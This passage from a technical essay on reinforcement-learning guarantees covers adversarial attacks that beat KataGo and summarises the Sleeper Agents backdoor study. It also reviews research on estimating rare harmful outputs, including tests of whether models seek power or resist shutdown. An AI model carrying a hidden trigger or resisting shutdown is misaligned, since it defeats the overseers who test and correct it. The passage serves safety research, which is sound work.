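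KataGo, though, is not a good example of a policy with a small return gap. Its reputation comes from its results against other players, and nobody knows how optimal play would do in a game with about $10^{172}$ possible states. Against at least one opponent, its return gap is large. KataGo wins half of its games on average against a copy of itself with the same amount of search. The adversary wins 97% against that copy, so KataGo falls at least 47 percentage points short of the best possible result against the kind of opponent it trained with. A related measure in game theory is *exploitability*, the amount by which a player's best opponent can beat the result of perfect play. Any adversary that wins gives a lower bound on exploitability, and a 97% win rate makes that bound high.

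The Go results show that a program with superhuman strength in ordinary play can still make blunders that an amateur would avoid, but they do not show that a policy close to the optimum would make them.

### Defenses in Go

In December 2022, KataGo's developers began starting 0.08% of self-play games from positions with looped groups. The equivalent in the plant would be starting some training runs with the alarm sounding. After this training, the original adversary lost all 50 games against a May 2023 version of KataGo that used only 32 visits. Wang and colleagues then trained the adversary further against the improved program, and it won 47% of games against it at 4,096 visits by using a slightly different looped group.

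In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) followed up by testing three defenses. The first was KataGo's own, after another year of training. The second was nine rounds of training in which an adversary learned to beat the program and the program then learned to resist it. The third replaced the program's convolutional network with a vision transformer, which can relate distant points on the board directly. A convolutional network builds up its view of the board from small neighborhoods, and some people had suspected that it was too local to recognize a large loop.

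| Defended program | Attack | Visits per move | Adversary's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo, December 2023 | Looped group | 4,096 | 65% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | "Gift" of two stones | 512 | 91% |
| KataGo, May 2024 | Looped group | 65,536 | 56% |
| After nine rounds of attack and defense | Looped group, last adversary of the series | 65,536 | 42% |
| After nine rounds of attack and defense | Looped group, separately trained adversary | 512 | 81% |
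| Vision transformer | Looped group | 65,536 | 78% |

All three defenses failed against new adversaries. In the "gift" attack, which exploits a weakness unrelated to loops, KataGo needlessly lets the adversary capture two stones, and then a rule against repeating positions stops it from capturing a stone in return.

The defenses still had some value. The separately trained adversary in the fifth row won only 4% of games when the program searched 4,096 positions per move. Tseng and colleagues also found that defending against any one fixed attack takes little computation. But what the program learns about one looped group does not carry over well to another, even when the two look nearly the same to people. Their adversaries kept finding variants, some of them with less than a tenth of the computation used to train the defended program.

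The vision transformer also failed, which rules out the convolutional network as the cause. Tseng and colleagues consider self-play the likely remaining explanation, because an opponent with the same strength and habits may never force the program to correct a mistaken rule. But they did not test a program trained in a different way, so the weakness might also come from deep learning in general. They suggest training against a varied population of opponents.

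Adding alarms to training may therefore fix only the controller's response to those particular alarms. This makes no difference in the three-state plant, where every alarm is the same state. But alarms in a real plant would vary in cause, timing and sensor readings, so a controller that handles a thousand of them correctly could still mishandle the next kind.

### Behavior tied to an absent trigger

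The failures in these experiments were unintended. In *Sleeper Agents*, Hubinger, Denison and colleagues (2024) planted one on purpose to see whether later training would remove it. They used language models, which generate text in response to a prompt. They trained the models to behave normally unless the prompt contained a particular trigger, and then to do something harmful, such as writing code with a security hole. Next, they put the models through standard safety training, which didn't include the trigger. After this training, the models still behaved harmfully when the trigger appeared.

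Prompts with the trigger appeared only in deployment, not in safety training, so the model's response to them could change only as a side effect of changes to its responses to other prompts. In this experiment, those side effects were too weak to remove the triggered response.

Because the researchers planted the behavior, the experiment doesn't show how often ordinary training would produce it or whether deceptive alignment is likely. But it is evidence against relying on safety training to remove such behavior once it exists.

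Alignment Research Center's *Estimating Tail Risk in Neural Networks* proposes estimating the probability of a catastrophic output without first finding an input that causes one. A model that behaves well only when it classifies its situation as training will probably misclassify it occasionally. These mistakes may be far too rare for any search to find. But a harmless model would almost never produce a complicated catastrophe by accident, so even rough estimates of each model's probability of catastrophe could distinguish the two.

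The estimate would have to come from the model's internal workings. As an illustration, the research group imagines a detector that reports a catastrophe only if an action is extreme in 20 respects at once. If a separate internal feature drives each of these, and each feature is active on one input in a hundred, the probability of all 20 together is

$$\left(\frac{1}{100}\right)^{20} = 10^{-40}$$

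No amount of random testing could measure a probability that small. But the calculation assumes that the features are independent. If the same inputs activated all 20, the probability would be one in a hundred. The group also says that it does not yet know how to build a suitable catastrophe detector, and that its methods have not yet outperformed importance sampling.

### Searching for inputs or studying activations

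Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, ran the comparison on three small language models, with one, two and four layers. These models produce text in *tokens*, which are words or parts of words. They generated random inputs of eight kinds, such as strings of Spanish tokens or fragments of computer code, and asked how often the model would choose a particular token next. To find the true frequencies, they ran each model on about 4.3 billion inputs of each kind. They then selected tokens with probabilities between one in a billion and one in 100,000.

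Each method could run the model 65,536 times, so random sampling would almost never produce the chosen token even once. Two methods used importance sampling. They searched for inputs that made the token more likely and then corrected for the search, as Uesato and colleagues had done with poses.

The most successful alternative works even if the model never chooses the token on the sampled inputs. It records the model's internal activations on ordinary inputs, splits each record into two uncorrelated parts, and treats the parts as independent. Pairing every first part with every second part turns 65,536 records into about 4.3 billion artificial combinations. The method then counts how many of these would make the model choose the token.

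Importance sampling was the most accurate method at all three model sizes, followed by recombining activations, which clearly beat random sampling. This is discouraging for detecting hidden triggers, because importance sampling has to find an input that causes the rare output, and a well-chosen trigger could make that search fail. Wu and Hilton give the extreme example of a model that outputs a cryptographic hash of its input. Anyone can estimate the probability of a given hash by treating the outputs as random, even though nobody can find an input that produces it.

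The experiment also tests a much simpler setting than the ones people worry about, where misbehavior may involve long outputs or a series of actions. It covers single-token outputs, inputs whose tokens are independent of each other, and models that were very small even by 2024 standards.

*Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) addresses the same task by dividing the rare event into stages. For example, one input in ten might bring the model fairly close to the unwanted output, and one in ten of those might bring it closer still. Five such stages give a probability of one in 100,000, but each stage needs only a modest number of samples. The paper also introduces a new rule for scoring estimates, because underestimates can hide a real failure and overestimates waste auditors' effort.

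### Forecasting failures from a small test

Even if nobody plants a trigger, a large language model can give harmful answers in deployment that testing missed. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) note in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* that a typical evaluation contains hundreds or thousands of queries, while a deployed model may answer billions in a day. If each query has a one-in-a-billion chance of producing a harmful answer, a test of 1,000 queries will almost certainly miss it, but a billion queries have a 63% chance of producing at least one.

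A language model's answers are partly random, so the same query can produce many harmless answers and then a harmful one. Jones and colleagues call the probability that a query produces a harmful answer its *elicitation probability*. They estimate this probability for each query in a small test and extrapolate from the largest values to a bigger set of queries.

Let $Q(n)$ be the elicitation probability that only one query in $n$ exceeds. Their method assumes that for large $n$

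$$-\log Q(n) = c\,n^{-k}$$

with constants $c$ and $k$ that they fit to the ten riskiest queries in the test. Suppose that $Q$ is $10^{-6}$ for $n = 100$ and $10^{-4}$ for $n = 1{,}000$. A tenfold increase in $n$ has reduced the exponent from 6 to 4, that is, by a third. The next tenfold increase reduces it by another third, to about 2.7, and the one after that to about 1.8. The forecast for the riskiest of 100,000 queries is therefore a probability of about 1.7%, although no query in the test came near that figure.

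In one set of experiments, researchers generated 100,000 queries for each of 19 dangerous chemical or biological substances, all meant to elicit instructions for making it. They used tests of 100 to 1,000 queries to forecast the highest elicitation probability among 10,000 to 90,000 queries. The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the truth in 72% of cases, but the average error was a factor of about 50, so some forecasts were far off. A simpler method, which fits a bell curve to all the queries instead of a line to the riskiest, had an average error of a factor of about 250. It underestimated the probability in 72% of cases, compared with 34% for the main method.

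A second set of experiments examined whether models seek power, resist being switched off or copy themselves elsewhere. The researchers asked multiple-choice questions and varied the general instructions that the model received beforehand. When no instructions in the small test had raised the probability of the model choosing the bad option above 0.5, the forecast of the highest probability was off by 0.14 on average.

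Many slightly risky queries can be as dangerous as one very risky query. The probability of at least one harmful answer to $n$ queries with elicitation probabilities $p_1, \dots, p_n$ is

$$1 - \prod_{i=1}^{n}(1-p_i)$$

If each query has a 0.00005 probability of getting an unsafe answer, the probability of at least one unsafe answer in 100,000 queries is 99%.

The main limitation is that test queries and deployment queries came from the same source. Jones and colleagues did not test how accurate their forecasts remain when users change their behavior or attackers adapt their queries to the model. They also extrapolated by a factor of at most 1,000, because checking a forecast for billions of queries would be too expensive. They tested Claude models from 2024, which Anthropic has since replaced several times.

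The forecasts also require risk to rise gradually from ordinary queries to the worst ones, which does not happen in the plant. The controller that ignores alarms has zero probability of ignoring one in the running state, so testing 100 running states gives 100 zeros and no trend to extrapolate. A hidden trigger would cause the same problem if the model were perfectly safe without it. The method is better suited to weaknesses that many queries expose slightly.

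The experiments establish that a model can behave well on nearly all queries and badly on a few, but they cannot determine how close such a model is to the best possible return. Although developers often use reinforcement learning in training large language models, no return gap is known for the models in these studies, so the forecasts, even where accurate, are not evidence about policies with a known gap.

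Elicitation probabilities are hard to measure in practice, since estimating a very small one can take thousands of answers to the same query. Jones and colleagues suggest importance sampling as a remedy. *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (2026) addresses this estimation problem for models that act as agents. It keeps the input fixed and estimates how likely a rare event is among the model's possible outputs, which complements a forecast across many inputs.

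## Does a value guarantee in every state close the gap?

Unlike the return gap, a sup-norm guarantee counts a mistake in the warning state in full, even if alarms almost never sound. Suppose the engineers could show that their controller's state gap is at most 1 in every state. That would rule out a controller that ignores every alarm, which has a state gap of 99 in *warning*, but not one that ignores about 1% of alarms at random. The guarantee also holds if the start states change but the dynamics stay the same, because the gap in deployment is an average of state gaps and so cannot exceed 1. It covers states reached late in a run as well, because each state's gap is discounted from that state onward. For the tank that overflows at step 459, a controller that never opens the drain has a state gap of nearly 100 just before the overflow.

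Game theory has a similar distinction. In a Nash equilibrium, no player can gain by changing strategy while the others keep theirs. Suppose a shop threatens a ruinous price war if a competitor opens next door. If the competitor stays away, the shop never has to carry out the threat and loses nothing by making it, so the two strategies can form a Nash equilibrium. Subgame perfection requires each strategy to be a best response from every position onward, including positions the players never reach. It rules out the threat if the shop would rather share the market than fight. A return gap of zero corresponds to the Nash condition, and a state gap of zero everywhere corresponds to subgame perfection.

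If players may fall short of the best response by a small $\varepsilon$, measured from the start of the game, they can still make terrible moves late on, because discounting shrinks the resulting losses. A sup-norm bound rules this out by measuring the shortfall at the moment of each move. An unreached position is also more dangerous in a game than in the plant, because an opponent can steer play toward it, as the adversaries in Go did.

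### How small errors in value grow

Engineers cannot observe a state gap directly, because they do not know the optimal values. The usual route to a sup-norm guarantee starts from estimates $\hat Q$ of the optimal action values, with a limit $e$ on the error in every state and for every action:

$$\left|\hat Q(s,a) - Q^*(s,a)\right| \le e$$

The controller then acts greedily, choosing the action with the highest estimate. Let $a$ be that action and $a^*$ a truly optimal one. Since $\hat Q(s,a) \ge \hat Q(s,a^*)$, the action loss satisfies

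$$Q^*(s,a^*) - Q^*(s,a) \le \left[\hat Q(s,a^*) + e\right] - \left[\hat Q(s,a) - e\right] \le 2e$$

By the performance difference lemma, a state gap is the expected discounted sum of the action losses from that state onward. Each loss is at most $2e$ and the discount weights add up to $1/(1-\gamma)$, so

$$\lVert V^* - V^\pi \rVert_\infty \le \frac{2e}{1-\gamma}$$

Kakade, who credits this bound to Bertsekas and to Singh and Yee (1994), gives an example in which the controller loses exactly as much as the bound allows. In one state, the controller can stay for a reward of 0 or go to a second state. Going earns a reward of 0.02, as does every later step in the second state. With $\gamma = 0.99$, staying once and then going loses only 0.02. An error of 0.01 in each of the two estimates can make the actions look equally good, so a greedy controller may stay. If it does, it faces the same choice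 with the same faulty estimates at every later step, so it stays forever and loses 2 in total.

The bound takes accurate estimates of $Q^*$ for granted, and a learner usually has to build them up in rounds. Value iteration starts from a guess at the state values and repeatedly applies the Bellman optimality equation to it. An exact round shrinks the largest error by at least a factor of $\gamma$. If each round also adds a new error of up to $e$, the total error settles at no more than

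$$e + \gamma e + \gamma^2 e + \cdots = \frac{e}{1-\gamma}$$

To choose an action, the controller looks one step ahead, which multiplies this error by $\gamma$. Inserting the result into the greedy bound gives

$$\lVert V^* - V^\pi \rVert_\infty \le \frac{2\gamma e}{(1-\gamma)^2}$$

*Approximate Modified Policy Iteration* derives the same limit for a family of algorithms that includes value iteration and policy iteration. If the learner also makes errors of up to $e'$ in picking the greedy action, the limit rises by $e'/(1-\gamma)^2$.

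With $\gamma = 0.99$ and $e = 0.01$, the bound is 198. The plant's values range only from 0 to 100, so the bound guarantees nothing, even though the error per round is only one ten-thousandth of that range. To guarantee a state gap of at most 1, the error in each round would have to stay below about 0.00005.

Approximate policy iteration can lose about this much. Kakade illustrates this with a chain of states taken from Bertsekas and Tsitsiklis. In each state, the agent can move one state closer to the end of the chain without penalty, or stay and incur a penalty. The best policy always moves and incurs no penalty.

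Suppose $\gamma$ is 0.99 and every estimate is accurate to within 0.01. The penalty for staying in state 1 is 0.02 per step, which the errors can just hide, so after one round the policy may stay there forever and lose 2. Moving on from state 2 now leads to that loss, so errors of the same size can hide a penalty of almost 0.04 per step for staying in state 2. After the next round, the policy may stay there and lose almost 4. Each round corrects the previous mistake but introduces a worse one in the next state. After 69 rounds the loss is 100, and it eventually approaches 200. In every round, an error in a single state is enough to cause this. Kakade concludes that the largest error, rather than an average, is the right one to control for a greedy algorithm.

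Most problems are easier than this chain. In the plant's warning state, the two actions differ in value by 99, so a controller whose estimates are wrong by 49 still closes the valve. Kakade also remarks that greedy methods often do better in practice than the bound suggests. But a guarantee has to cover the worst case, so the engineers need either very small errors or extra knowledge about the problem.

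### The cost of data for every state

A simulator that can start in any state removes the problem of rarity, because the learner can simulate as many alarms as it needs. But the lower bound reported by Chi and colleagues grows as $1/\varepsilon^2$, and for $\gamma = 0.99$ and $\varepsilon = 1$ it is still about a million samples of each action in each state. Backgammon has $10^{20}$ states, so the total would exceed $10^{26}$ samples.

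*Model-Based Reinforcement Learning with a Generative Model is Minimax Optimal* (Agarwal, Kakade and Yang, 2020) proves that the most obvious method matches this lower bound, up to logarithmic factors. The learner samples every action in every state equally often, uses the observed frequencies as a model of the environment, and finds an optimal policy for that model.

Their proof also avoids the amplification from the greedy bound. To guarantee a state gap of 1 using that bound, a learner would need action values accurate to 0.005, which takes about 40,000 times as many samples as an accuracy of 1. The amplification still applies to errors in solving the model, where an error of 0.001 can add 0.9 to the final state gap, but more computation can reduce those errors without new data.

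A guarantee for every state does not require an accurate model of every state. With more than about a million states, $\gamma = 0.99$ and $\varepsilon = 1$, the method takes fewer samples than the model has transition probabilities, so most of its estimates of them must be poor. The policy can still be good everywhere, because it depends on the average value of the next state, which is easier to estimate than the probability of each next state.

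Engineers who can choose the start states can also start some runs in the dangerous states. The visitation-ratio bound limits the state gap in any start state $s$ to $\varepsilon/\rho(s)$, where $\rho(s)$ is the probability that a run starts in $s$. If 1% of runs start with the alarm sounding, a return gap of 0.01 limits the state gap in *warning* to 1. This works well if the engineers can name a few dangerous states. If they spread the starts evenly over $N$ states, the limit becomes $N\varepsilon$, which is too large to be useful for backgammon because the game has so many states.

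Without a simulator or a choice of start states, a learner has to wait for rare states to occur. If no policy reaches a state with a probability above $p$ per run, the learner needs about $1/p$ runs on average to see it once. In the plant, an alarm sounds in about one run in a thousand. Before the first alarm, a normal plant produces the same records as one whose valve is fitted backwards, so that closing it causes the ruin. Any fixed choice of action at the first alarm has a state gap of about 99 in one of these two plants, and a coin flip has a gap of about 50 in both. So no algorithm can guarantee a small sup norm in both plants from data without alarms.

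### States that exploration leaves out

Theorists of exploration know about this obstacle, and most avoid it by aiming for a weaker guarantee. Jin, Simchowitz and colleagues (2020), in *Reward-Free Exploration for Reinforcement Learning*, study an agent that first explores without rewards and only then receives a reward function. The agent must use the data it has already collected to compute a near-optimal policy for that reward function, and for any number of others. The setting suits designers who revise their rewards by trial and error.

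The guarantee covers every reward function with values between 0 and 1, but the data need not cover every state. Jin and colleagues call a state *$\delta$-significant* at a given step if some policy reaches it at that step with probability at least $\delta$. In their illustration, even the best policy for reaching a certain state gets there only once in a million runs. With $\delta = 10^{-5}$, that state is insignificant, and the algorithm provides no guarantee about it.

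For each state and step, the algorithm trains policies on a task that gives a reward of 1 for being in that state at that step and 0 otherwise. It then collects runs using policies picked at random from all those it has learned. With $S$ states, $A$ actions and runs of $H$ steps, no policy reaches a significant state and takes a given action there more than $2SAH$ times as often as that state and action appear together in the data. This ratio is a kind of concentrability coefficient that covers only significant states.

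The first-entry argument shows why the return allows the algorithm to ignore the others. There are at most $SH$ combinations of a state and a step. The agent reaches each insignificant one with probability below $\delta$, and at most $H$ units of reward are at stake from there. Ignoring all of them costs at most

$$SH \times \delta \times H = SH^2\delta$$

Jin and colleagues set $\delta = \varepsilon/(2SH^2)$, which limits this cost to $\varepsilon/2$ and leaves the other half of the tolerance for errors elsewhere.

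If every plant run lasts exactly 100 steps and the tolerance is 1, or 1% of the maximum return, $\delta$ is about 0.000017. The probability of an alarm at any step is at most 0.00001, which is below $\delta$, so the warning state is insignificant. With a tolerance of 0.1, $\delta$ falls to 0.0000017 and the algorithm must cover the warning state, but if alarms were ten times rarer, it could ignore that state again.

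Adding more reward functions does not help. Suppose the reward is 1 for closing the valve during an alarm and 0 for everything else. The best possible return is about 0.001 per run, so a controller that never closes the valve is still well within 0.1 of the optimum.

*End-to-End Efficient RL for Linear Bellman Complete MDPs with Deterministic Transitions* (Mhammedi, Rakhlin and Okolo, 2026) explains the same reasoning with an imaginary environment in which every hard-to-reach state ends the run. A policy that is optimal there is near-optimal in the real environment, because runs rarely reach those states. The paper says that such states "can be safely ignored", which is true if only the return matters. But in a version of the plant where every alarm ends the run, all controllers are optimal, whatever they would do about the valve. The argument also assumes nonnegative rewards, so a large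 penalty for catastrophe would invalidate it unless the designers first shifted and rescaled the rewards.

Even this limited coverage takes many runs. The algorithm of Jin and colleagues needs on the order of $H^5S^2A/\varepsilon^2$ runs, plus a term that matters less as $\varepsilon$ shrinks. Later algorithms reduced $H^5$ to $H^3$. *Improved Bounds for Reward-Agnostic and Reward-Free Exploration* (Ridel and Cohen, 2026) proves that no further reduction is possible, apart from logarithmic factors, when the dynamics may change from step to step. With $H^3$, the formula gives $10^{15}$ runs, ignoring constant factors, for $S = 1{,}000$ states, $A = 10$ actions, $H = 100$ steps and a tolerance of $\varepsilon = 0.1$.

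Li, Yan and colleagues (2023), in *Minimax-Optimal Reward-Agnostic Exploration in Reinforcement Learning*, reduce the number of samples needed by a factor of $S$ by preparing for a limited list of reward functions rather than every possible one. All these papers measure success by the average return from the start states, and they use "coverage" for something weaker than a sup-norm guarantee.

### When there are too many states for a table

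In large problems, a learner can visit only a tiny fraction of the states, so any guarantee for the rest must come from generalization. A common approach is to describe each state-action pair by $d$ numbers, called features, and estimate the action value as a weighted sum of those features. If some weights give a small error in every state, the greedy bound applies to a learner that finds those weights.

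Du, Kakade and colleagues (2019) prove in *Is a Good Representation Sufficient for Sample Efficient Reinforcement Learning?* that a learner may need a number of runs exponential in $H$ to find a near-optimal policy, where each run has $H$ steps and a total reward between 0 and 1. This holds even when weighted sums of $d$ features approximate the action values of every policy with a largest error of about $\sqrt{H/d}$. For 50 steps and 5,000 features, that error is 0.1, up to a constant factor.

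A tree of choices shows how this can happen. At each of 50 steps the agent goes left or right, and exactly one of the $2^{50}$ paths, about $10^{15}$, ends in a reward of 1. Nothing along the way indicates which path it is, and the features need not reveal it either. A space with $d$ dimensions has room for exponentially many nearly perpendicular directions, so each choice in the tree can have its own. At every step, weights that point in the winning choice's direction give that choice a value of 1 and all others a value of nearly 0. Good weights therefore exist, but the agent cannot tell which direction they point in until it has found the reward.

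The result holds even if the agent knows all the transitions in advance and lacks only the rewards, so better exploration of the dynamics would not help. Du and colleagues suggest that the difficulty is another form of distribution mismatch, because the agent does not know which states need small errors. Their result requires only a near-optimal return from one start state. A sup-norm guarantee would imply such a return, so it must be at least as hard to obtain in the worst case.

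Features that fit better can remove the obstacle. Du and colleagues report that Lattimore and Szepesvári soon proved a matching positive result for learners with a simulator, if the features approximate the action values of all policies closely enough. Other work assumes *linear Bellman completeness*, meaning that applying the Bellman optimality equation to any weighted sum of the features gives another weighted sum of the features. According to Mhammedi and colleagues, a moderate number of samples is enough under this assumption, but the general algorithms that achieve this require too much computation to be practical.

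Researchers have found efficient algorithms for special cases. One from 2024 works when there are few actions. Mhammedi and colleagues add the case of many actions if each action leads to a single predictable next state, though rewards and start states may be random.

These assumptions can let the learner apply what it learned in common states to rare ones. If the warning state's features are a combination of features the learner has often seen elsewhere, it can work out the values there without ever hearing an alarm. Mhammedi and colleagues look for a small set of policies whose average features can be combined to give the average features of every other policy. But a feature active only during alarms contributes almost nothing to such an average, and their method can miss it because it tolerates small errors in these combinations. The final guarantee again concerns the average return from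 the start states.

### Harm that the model or the reward leaves out

A guarantee "in every state" covers only the states in the model, because the sup norm takes its maximum over those states. Like the average, the sup norm therefore misses states that appear only in deployment.

The values in the formula also count only reward. Suppose the running plant produces waste water. Treating it gives a reward of 0.98 per step and dumping it in the river gives 1, and the designers left the river out of the reward. A controller that always treats the water loses 0.02 per step, or about 2 in total, so it fails a sup-norm test with a bound of 1. To pass, a controller has to dump waste for at least about half of its discounted running time. With a bound of 0.1, it has to dump for at least about 95% of that time. A tighter guarantee forces the controller to pollute more because it requires the controller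 to be closer to optimal for a reward that ignores the river.

The designers can correct this by subtracting more than 0.02 from the reward for each step of dumping. If they collected their data by reward-free exploration, they could compute a new policy without running the plant again. But someone has to notice the harm first, and the new reward can depend only on quantities in the recorded data. A plant whose sensors stop at the outflow pipe has no data on the river.

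### Traps

A state gap compares the policy's expected return from a state with the best expected return still achievable from there. In *ruined*, every controller gets the same return, so the state gap is zero for all of them. An irreversible mistake therefore increases the gap only in states that come before it.

A mistake with delayed consequences may produce only a small gap, because discounting shrinks the later loss. Suppose the controller must decide at the first step whether to grease a pump. If it doesn't, the pump will fail 459 steps later and ruin the plant, and no later action can prevent this. Skipping the grease lowers the value of the first state by about $0.99^{459} \times 100 \approx 0.99$. In every later state, the best remaining value already includes the coming failure, so a controller that skips the grease but does everything else correctly has a gap of zero there. This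 controller meets a sup-norm bound of 1 and still ruins the plant in every run. The guarantee protects against wrong actions in late states, but not against an early action with late effects unless the designers raise $\gamma$ or lower the bound.

Traps are a larger problem for guarantees about agents that learn while they operate. Kakade considers an agent that learns in one unbroken run, with no simulator and no way to return to the start. Such an agent has to make mistakes while it learns, so he counts them, defining a mistake as a step at which the agent's expected return from then on is more than $\varepsilon$ below the best possible return from its current state. Researchers now call an algorithm PAC-MDP (PAC stands for "probably approximately correct") if, with high probability, the number of such steps stays below a polynomial limit, however long the run lasts. Kakade's limit grows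 roughly as $S^2A$, where $S$ is the number of states and $A$ is the number of actions.

His algorithm is a version of R-max, which treats any state it does not know well as if it offered the highest possible reward. This optimism makes the agent seek out unfamiliar states. In such a state, the agent chooses the action it has tried least often there, until it has tried every action many times.

In the plant, the agent either ignores the first alarm, or closes the valve and then ignores the second. The plant is in ruins by the second alarm at the latest. With a tolerance of 1, the agent has made at most two mistakes by this count, one per alarm, so it easily meets the guarantee. Before the alarms, ruin is so unlikely within the discounted horizon that the agent's expected return is within about 0.1 of the best. Once the plant is ruined, the agent earns nothing forever, but that is the best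 possible return from that state, so every later step counts as optimal.

Kakade states that his theorem guarantees near-optimal behavior only from the states the agent "happens to visit". To draw conclusions about total reward, he needs further assumptions that in effect exclude traps by requiring that the agent can always recover from its mistakes. Limiting the number of mistakes is useful in such an environment, but it isn't enough in the plant, where a single mistake can be irreversible.

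A more careful algorithm cannot solve this by itself. At the first alarm, an agent with no prior knowledge cannot tell whether its plant's valve is fitted normally or backwards. Each action it could take would ruin one of the two kinds of plant. To survive the first alarm reliably, it needs information about the valve from a simulator, other plants or someone who knows how it works.

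## Does a guarantee on each action close the gap?

An engineer who knows how the valve works can ignore values and require the controller to close the valve whenever an alarm sounds. This would be an *action-level guarantee*, a bound that holds in each state separately, on either the action loss or the probability of a forbidden action. Like the sup norm, it doesn't weaken when alarms are rare.

### From values to actions and back

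Bounds on state gaps and bounds on action losses imply each other, up to a constant factor. Suppose first that the state gap is at most $\varepsilon$ in every state. If the policy takes action $a$ in state $s$ and then carries on as usual, it earns $Q^\pi(s,a)$, which cannot exceed $Q^*(s,a)$. Averaging over the policy's actions gives

$$V^*(s) - V^\pi(s) = \sum_a \pi(a \mid s)\left[V^*(s) - Q^\pi(s,a)\right] \ge \sum_a \pi(a \mid s)\,\ell(s,a)$$

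The right side is the expected action loss in $s$, so that is at most $\varepsilon$ too.

Now suppose instead that the expected action loss is at most $\delta$ in every state. As in the greedy bound, the performance difference lemma then gives

$$V^*(s) - V^\pi(s) \le \frac{\delta}{1-\gamma}$$

With $\gamma = 0.99$, a policy's total discounted loss can be as much as 100 times its loss at each step. For example, Kakade's controller that stays where it is forever loses 0.02 at each step and 2 in total.

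Testers cannot measure an action loss directly, because it depends on the optimal values. Wagenmaker, Simchowitz and Jamieson (2021), in *Beyond No Regret*, prove a version of the second link without this problem, for runs of $H$ steps. It uses the shortfall, which is how much more return the best action would give than the policy's action if the policy chose every later action. If this shortfall is at most $\varepsilon/H$ in every state at every step, the return gap is at most $\varepsilon$. A tester with a simulator can estimate the shortfall by trying each action in a state and then letting the controller continue. For the controller that ignores every alarm, this test would give a shortfall of 98.9 in the warning state.

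### Small risks that repeat

A deterministic controller takes only one action in each state, so the first link bounds the loss of that action. If the bound is below 98.999, a deterministic controller at the plant must close the valve. If a controller instead chooses at random, and takes an action with loss $\ell$ with probability $p$, the bound only requires $p\,\ell \le \varepsilon$. With $\varepsilon = 1$, such a controller can ignore about 1% of alarms.

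The probability that it ruins the plant within $n$ alarms is

$$1 - 0.99^n$$

which is 1% for one alarm, 10% for ten and 63% for a hundred. If the plant takes one step per second, a hundred alarms take about four months. And if 1,000 plants use this controller, it will ruin about ten of them at their first alarm.

The state gap does not include this accumulation because discounting gives the next alarm almost no weight in the warning state's value. Catastrophe can therefore be nearly certain over many visits or many copies, even if expected loss is limited in every state.

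To keep the probability of ruin below $q$ over $n$ alarms, the engineers need $p$ to be about $q/n$ or less. For a 1% risk over 100 alarms, that means at most one ignored alarm in 10,000 and a state gap of at most about 0.01. If the plant runs forever, no fixed positive $p$ keeps the probability of ruin below $q$.

One remedy is to remove the randomness after training by always taking the policy's most probable action. With $A$ actions, that action has probability at least $1/A$. Its probability times its loss is at most $\varepsilon$, so its loss is at most $A\varepsilon$. In the plant, $A\varepsilon$ is 2, far below the loss from ignoring an alarm, so the modified controller always closes the valve. This works only because the original controller already met the bound of $\varepsilon$. If a controller's most probable action in some state is wrong, removing the randomness makes it take that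 action on every visit, and every copy fails in the same way.

### The action gap

Engineers can get a deterministic controller by estimating action values and acting greedily. The general bound on the resulting loss is pessimistic, because it allows every error in the estimates to cause a wrong choice. Many errors are harmless, as Farahmand shows in *Action-Gap Phenomenon in Reinforcement Learning* (2011). The *action gap* $g(s)$ is the difference in optimal value between the best and the second-best action in state $s$. Suppose that every estimate in the state is off by less than half of it. Then, for the best action $a^*$ and any other action $a$,

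$$\hat Q(s,a^*) > Q^*(s,a^*) - \frac{g(s)}{2} \ge Q^*(s,a) + \frac{g(s)}{2} > \hat Q(s,a)$$

so the greedy choice is optimal. Making the estimates more accurate would not improve it.

Farahmand illustrates the effect with a chain of 500 states and $\gamma = 0.95$. After $k$ rounds of value iteration, the largest error in the estimates falls in proportion to $\gamma^k$, but the greedy policy's loss falls roughly as $\gamma^{1.85k}$. Over 100 rounds, the error shrinks by a factor of about 170 and the loss by a factor of about 13,000.

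His theorem covers problems with two actions. It assumes that an optimal policy spends at most a fraction $c\,t^\zeta$ of its time in states with a positive action gap of $t$ or less. A larger $\zeta$ means near-ties are rarer. If the largest error in the estimates is $e$, the average loss is at most proportional to $e^{1+\zeta}$. With $\zeta = 1$, halving the error divides the bound by four.

This helps safety in one respect, because catastrophic choices often have large gaps. Farahmand, Precup and colleagues (2014) point out in *Classification-based Approximate Policy Iteration* that as the gap grows, a wrong choice becomes less likely but loses more value. Their method trains a classifier to choose the greedy action and weights each mistake by the estimated action gap. They warn that weighting all mistakes equally can lead to surprisingly bad policies.

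In the plant with two decisions, where a poor setting loses 0.1 per step, a million steps of data contain about ten alarms. If all mistakes count equally, the setting has 100,000 times the total weight of the valve. Weighting mistakes in proportion to the gap reduces that ratio to about 100, but the valve still has no weight if the data contain no alarms.

The half-gap rule has the same limitation. It requires a bound on the error in each state where it is applied, and errors tend to be largest in states with the least data. Farahmand also proves a version of his theorem for average error, weighting each state by how often an optimal policy visits it. In the plant, an average error of 0.0005 is enough to make the greedy controller ignore every alarm, because all of the error can be in the warning state.

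Some catastrophes also have small gaps. The gap measures discounted reward, so it is small if the harm comes late or is improbable. In the pump example, the pump fails 459 steps after the controller neglects to grease it, so the gap is only about 0.99 and errors of 0.5 can hide it. An action that ruins the plant immediately, but only one time in a thousand, has a loss of about 0.1, the same as a poor setting.

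### The cost of finding the right action in a rare state

The half-gap rule suggests a direct approach, in which the learner gathers enough data in each state to tell the best action from the others. If two actions differ in value by $\Delta$, on a scale from 0 to 1, telling them apart takes on the order of $1/\Delta^2$ samples of each. If a run reaches the state and tries the action with probability $w$, each sample takes about $1/w$ runs. The total is of the order of

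$$\frac{1}{w\,\Delta^2}$$

Wagenmaker and colleagues make this argument rigorous. For each step of a run, they take the exploration policy that minimizes the number of runs needed for the hardest state and action, and they measure difficulty by adding up these numbers over all steps. They prove that in some environments no algorithm can reliably identify the optimal policy in fewer runs than this total, and that their own algorithm, MOCA, matches it up to logarithmic factors and factors that depend on the length of a run.

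The relevant $w$ is the highest probability of reaching the state under any policy, which may be much higher than under a good policy. In the motivating example for MOCA, the first state has two actions. The better one leads to a common state with probability $1-p$ and to a rare state with probability $p$, while the worse one always leads to the rare state. An algorithm that tries to limit lost reward during learning mostly takes the better action, so it needs on the order of $1/(p\Delta^2)$ runs to find the right action in the rare state. MOCA deliberately takes the worse action to reach that state and needs only about $1/\Delta^2$ runs, which is a factor of 1,000 fewer when $p = 0.001$.

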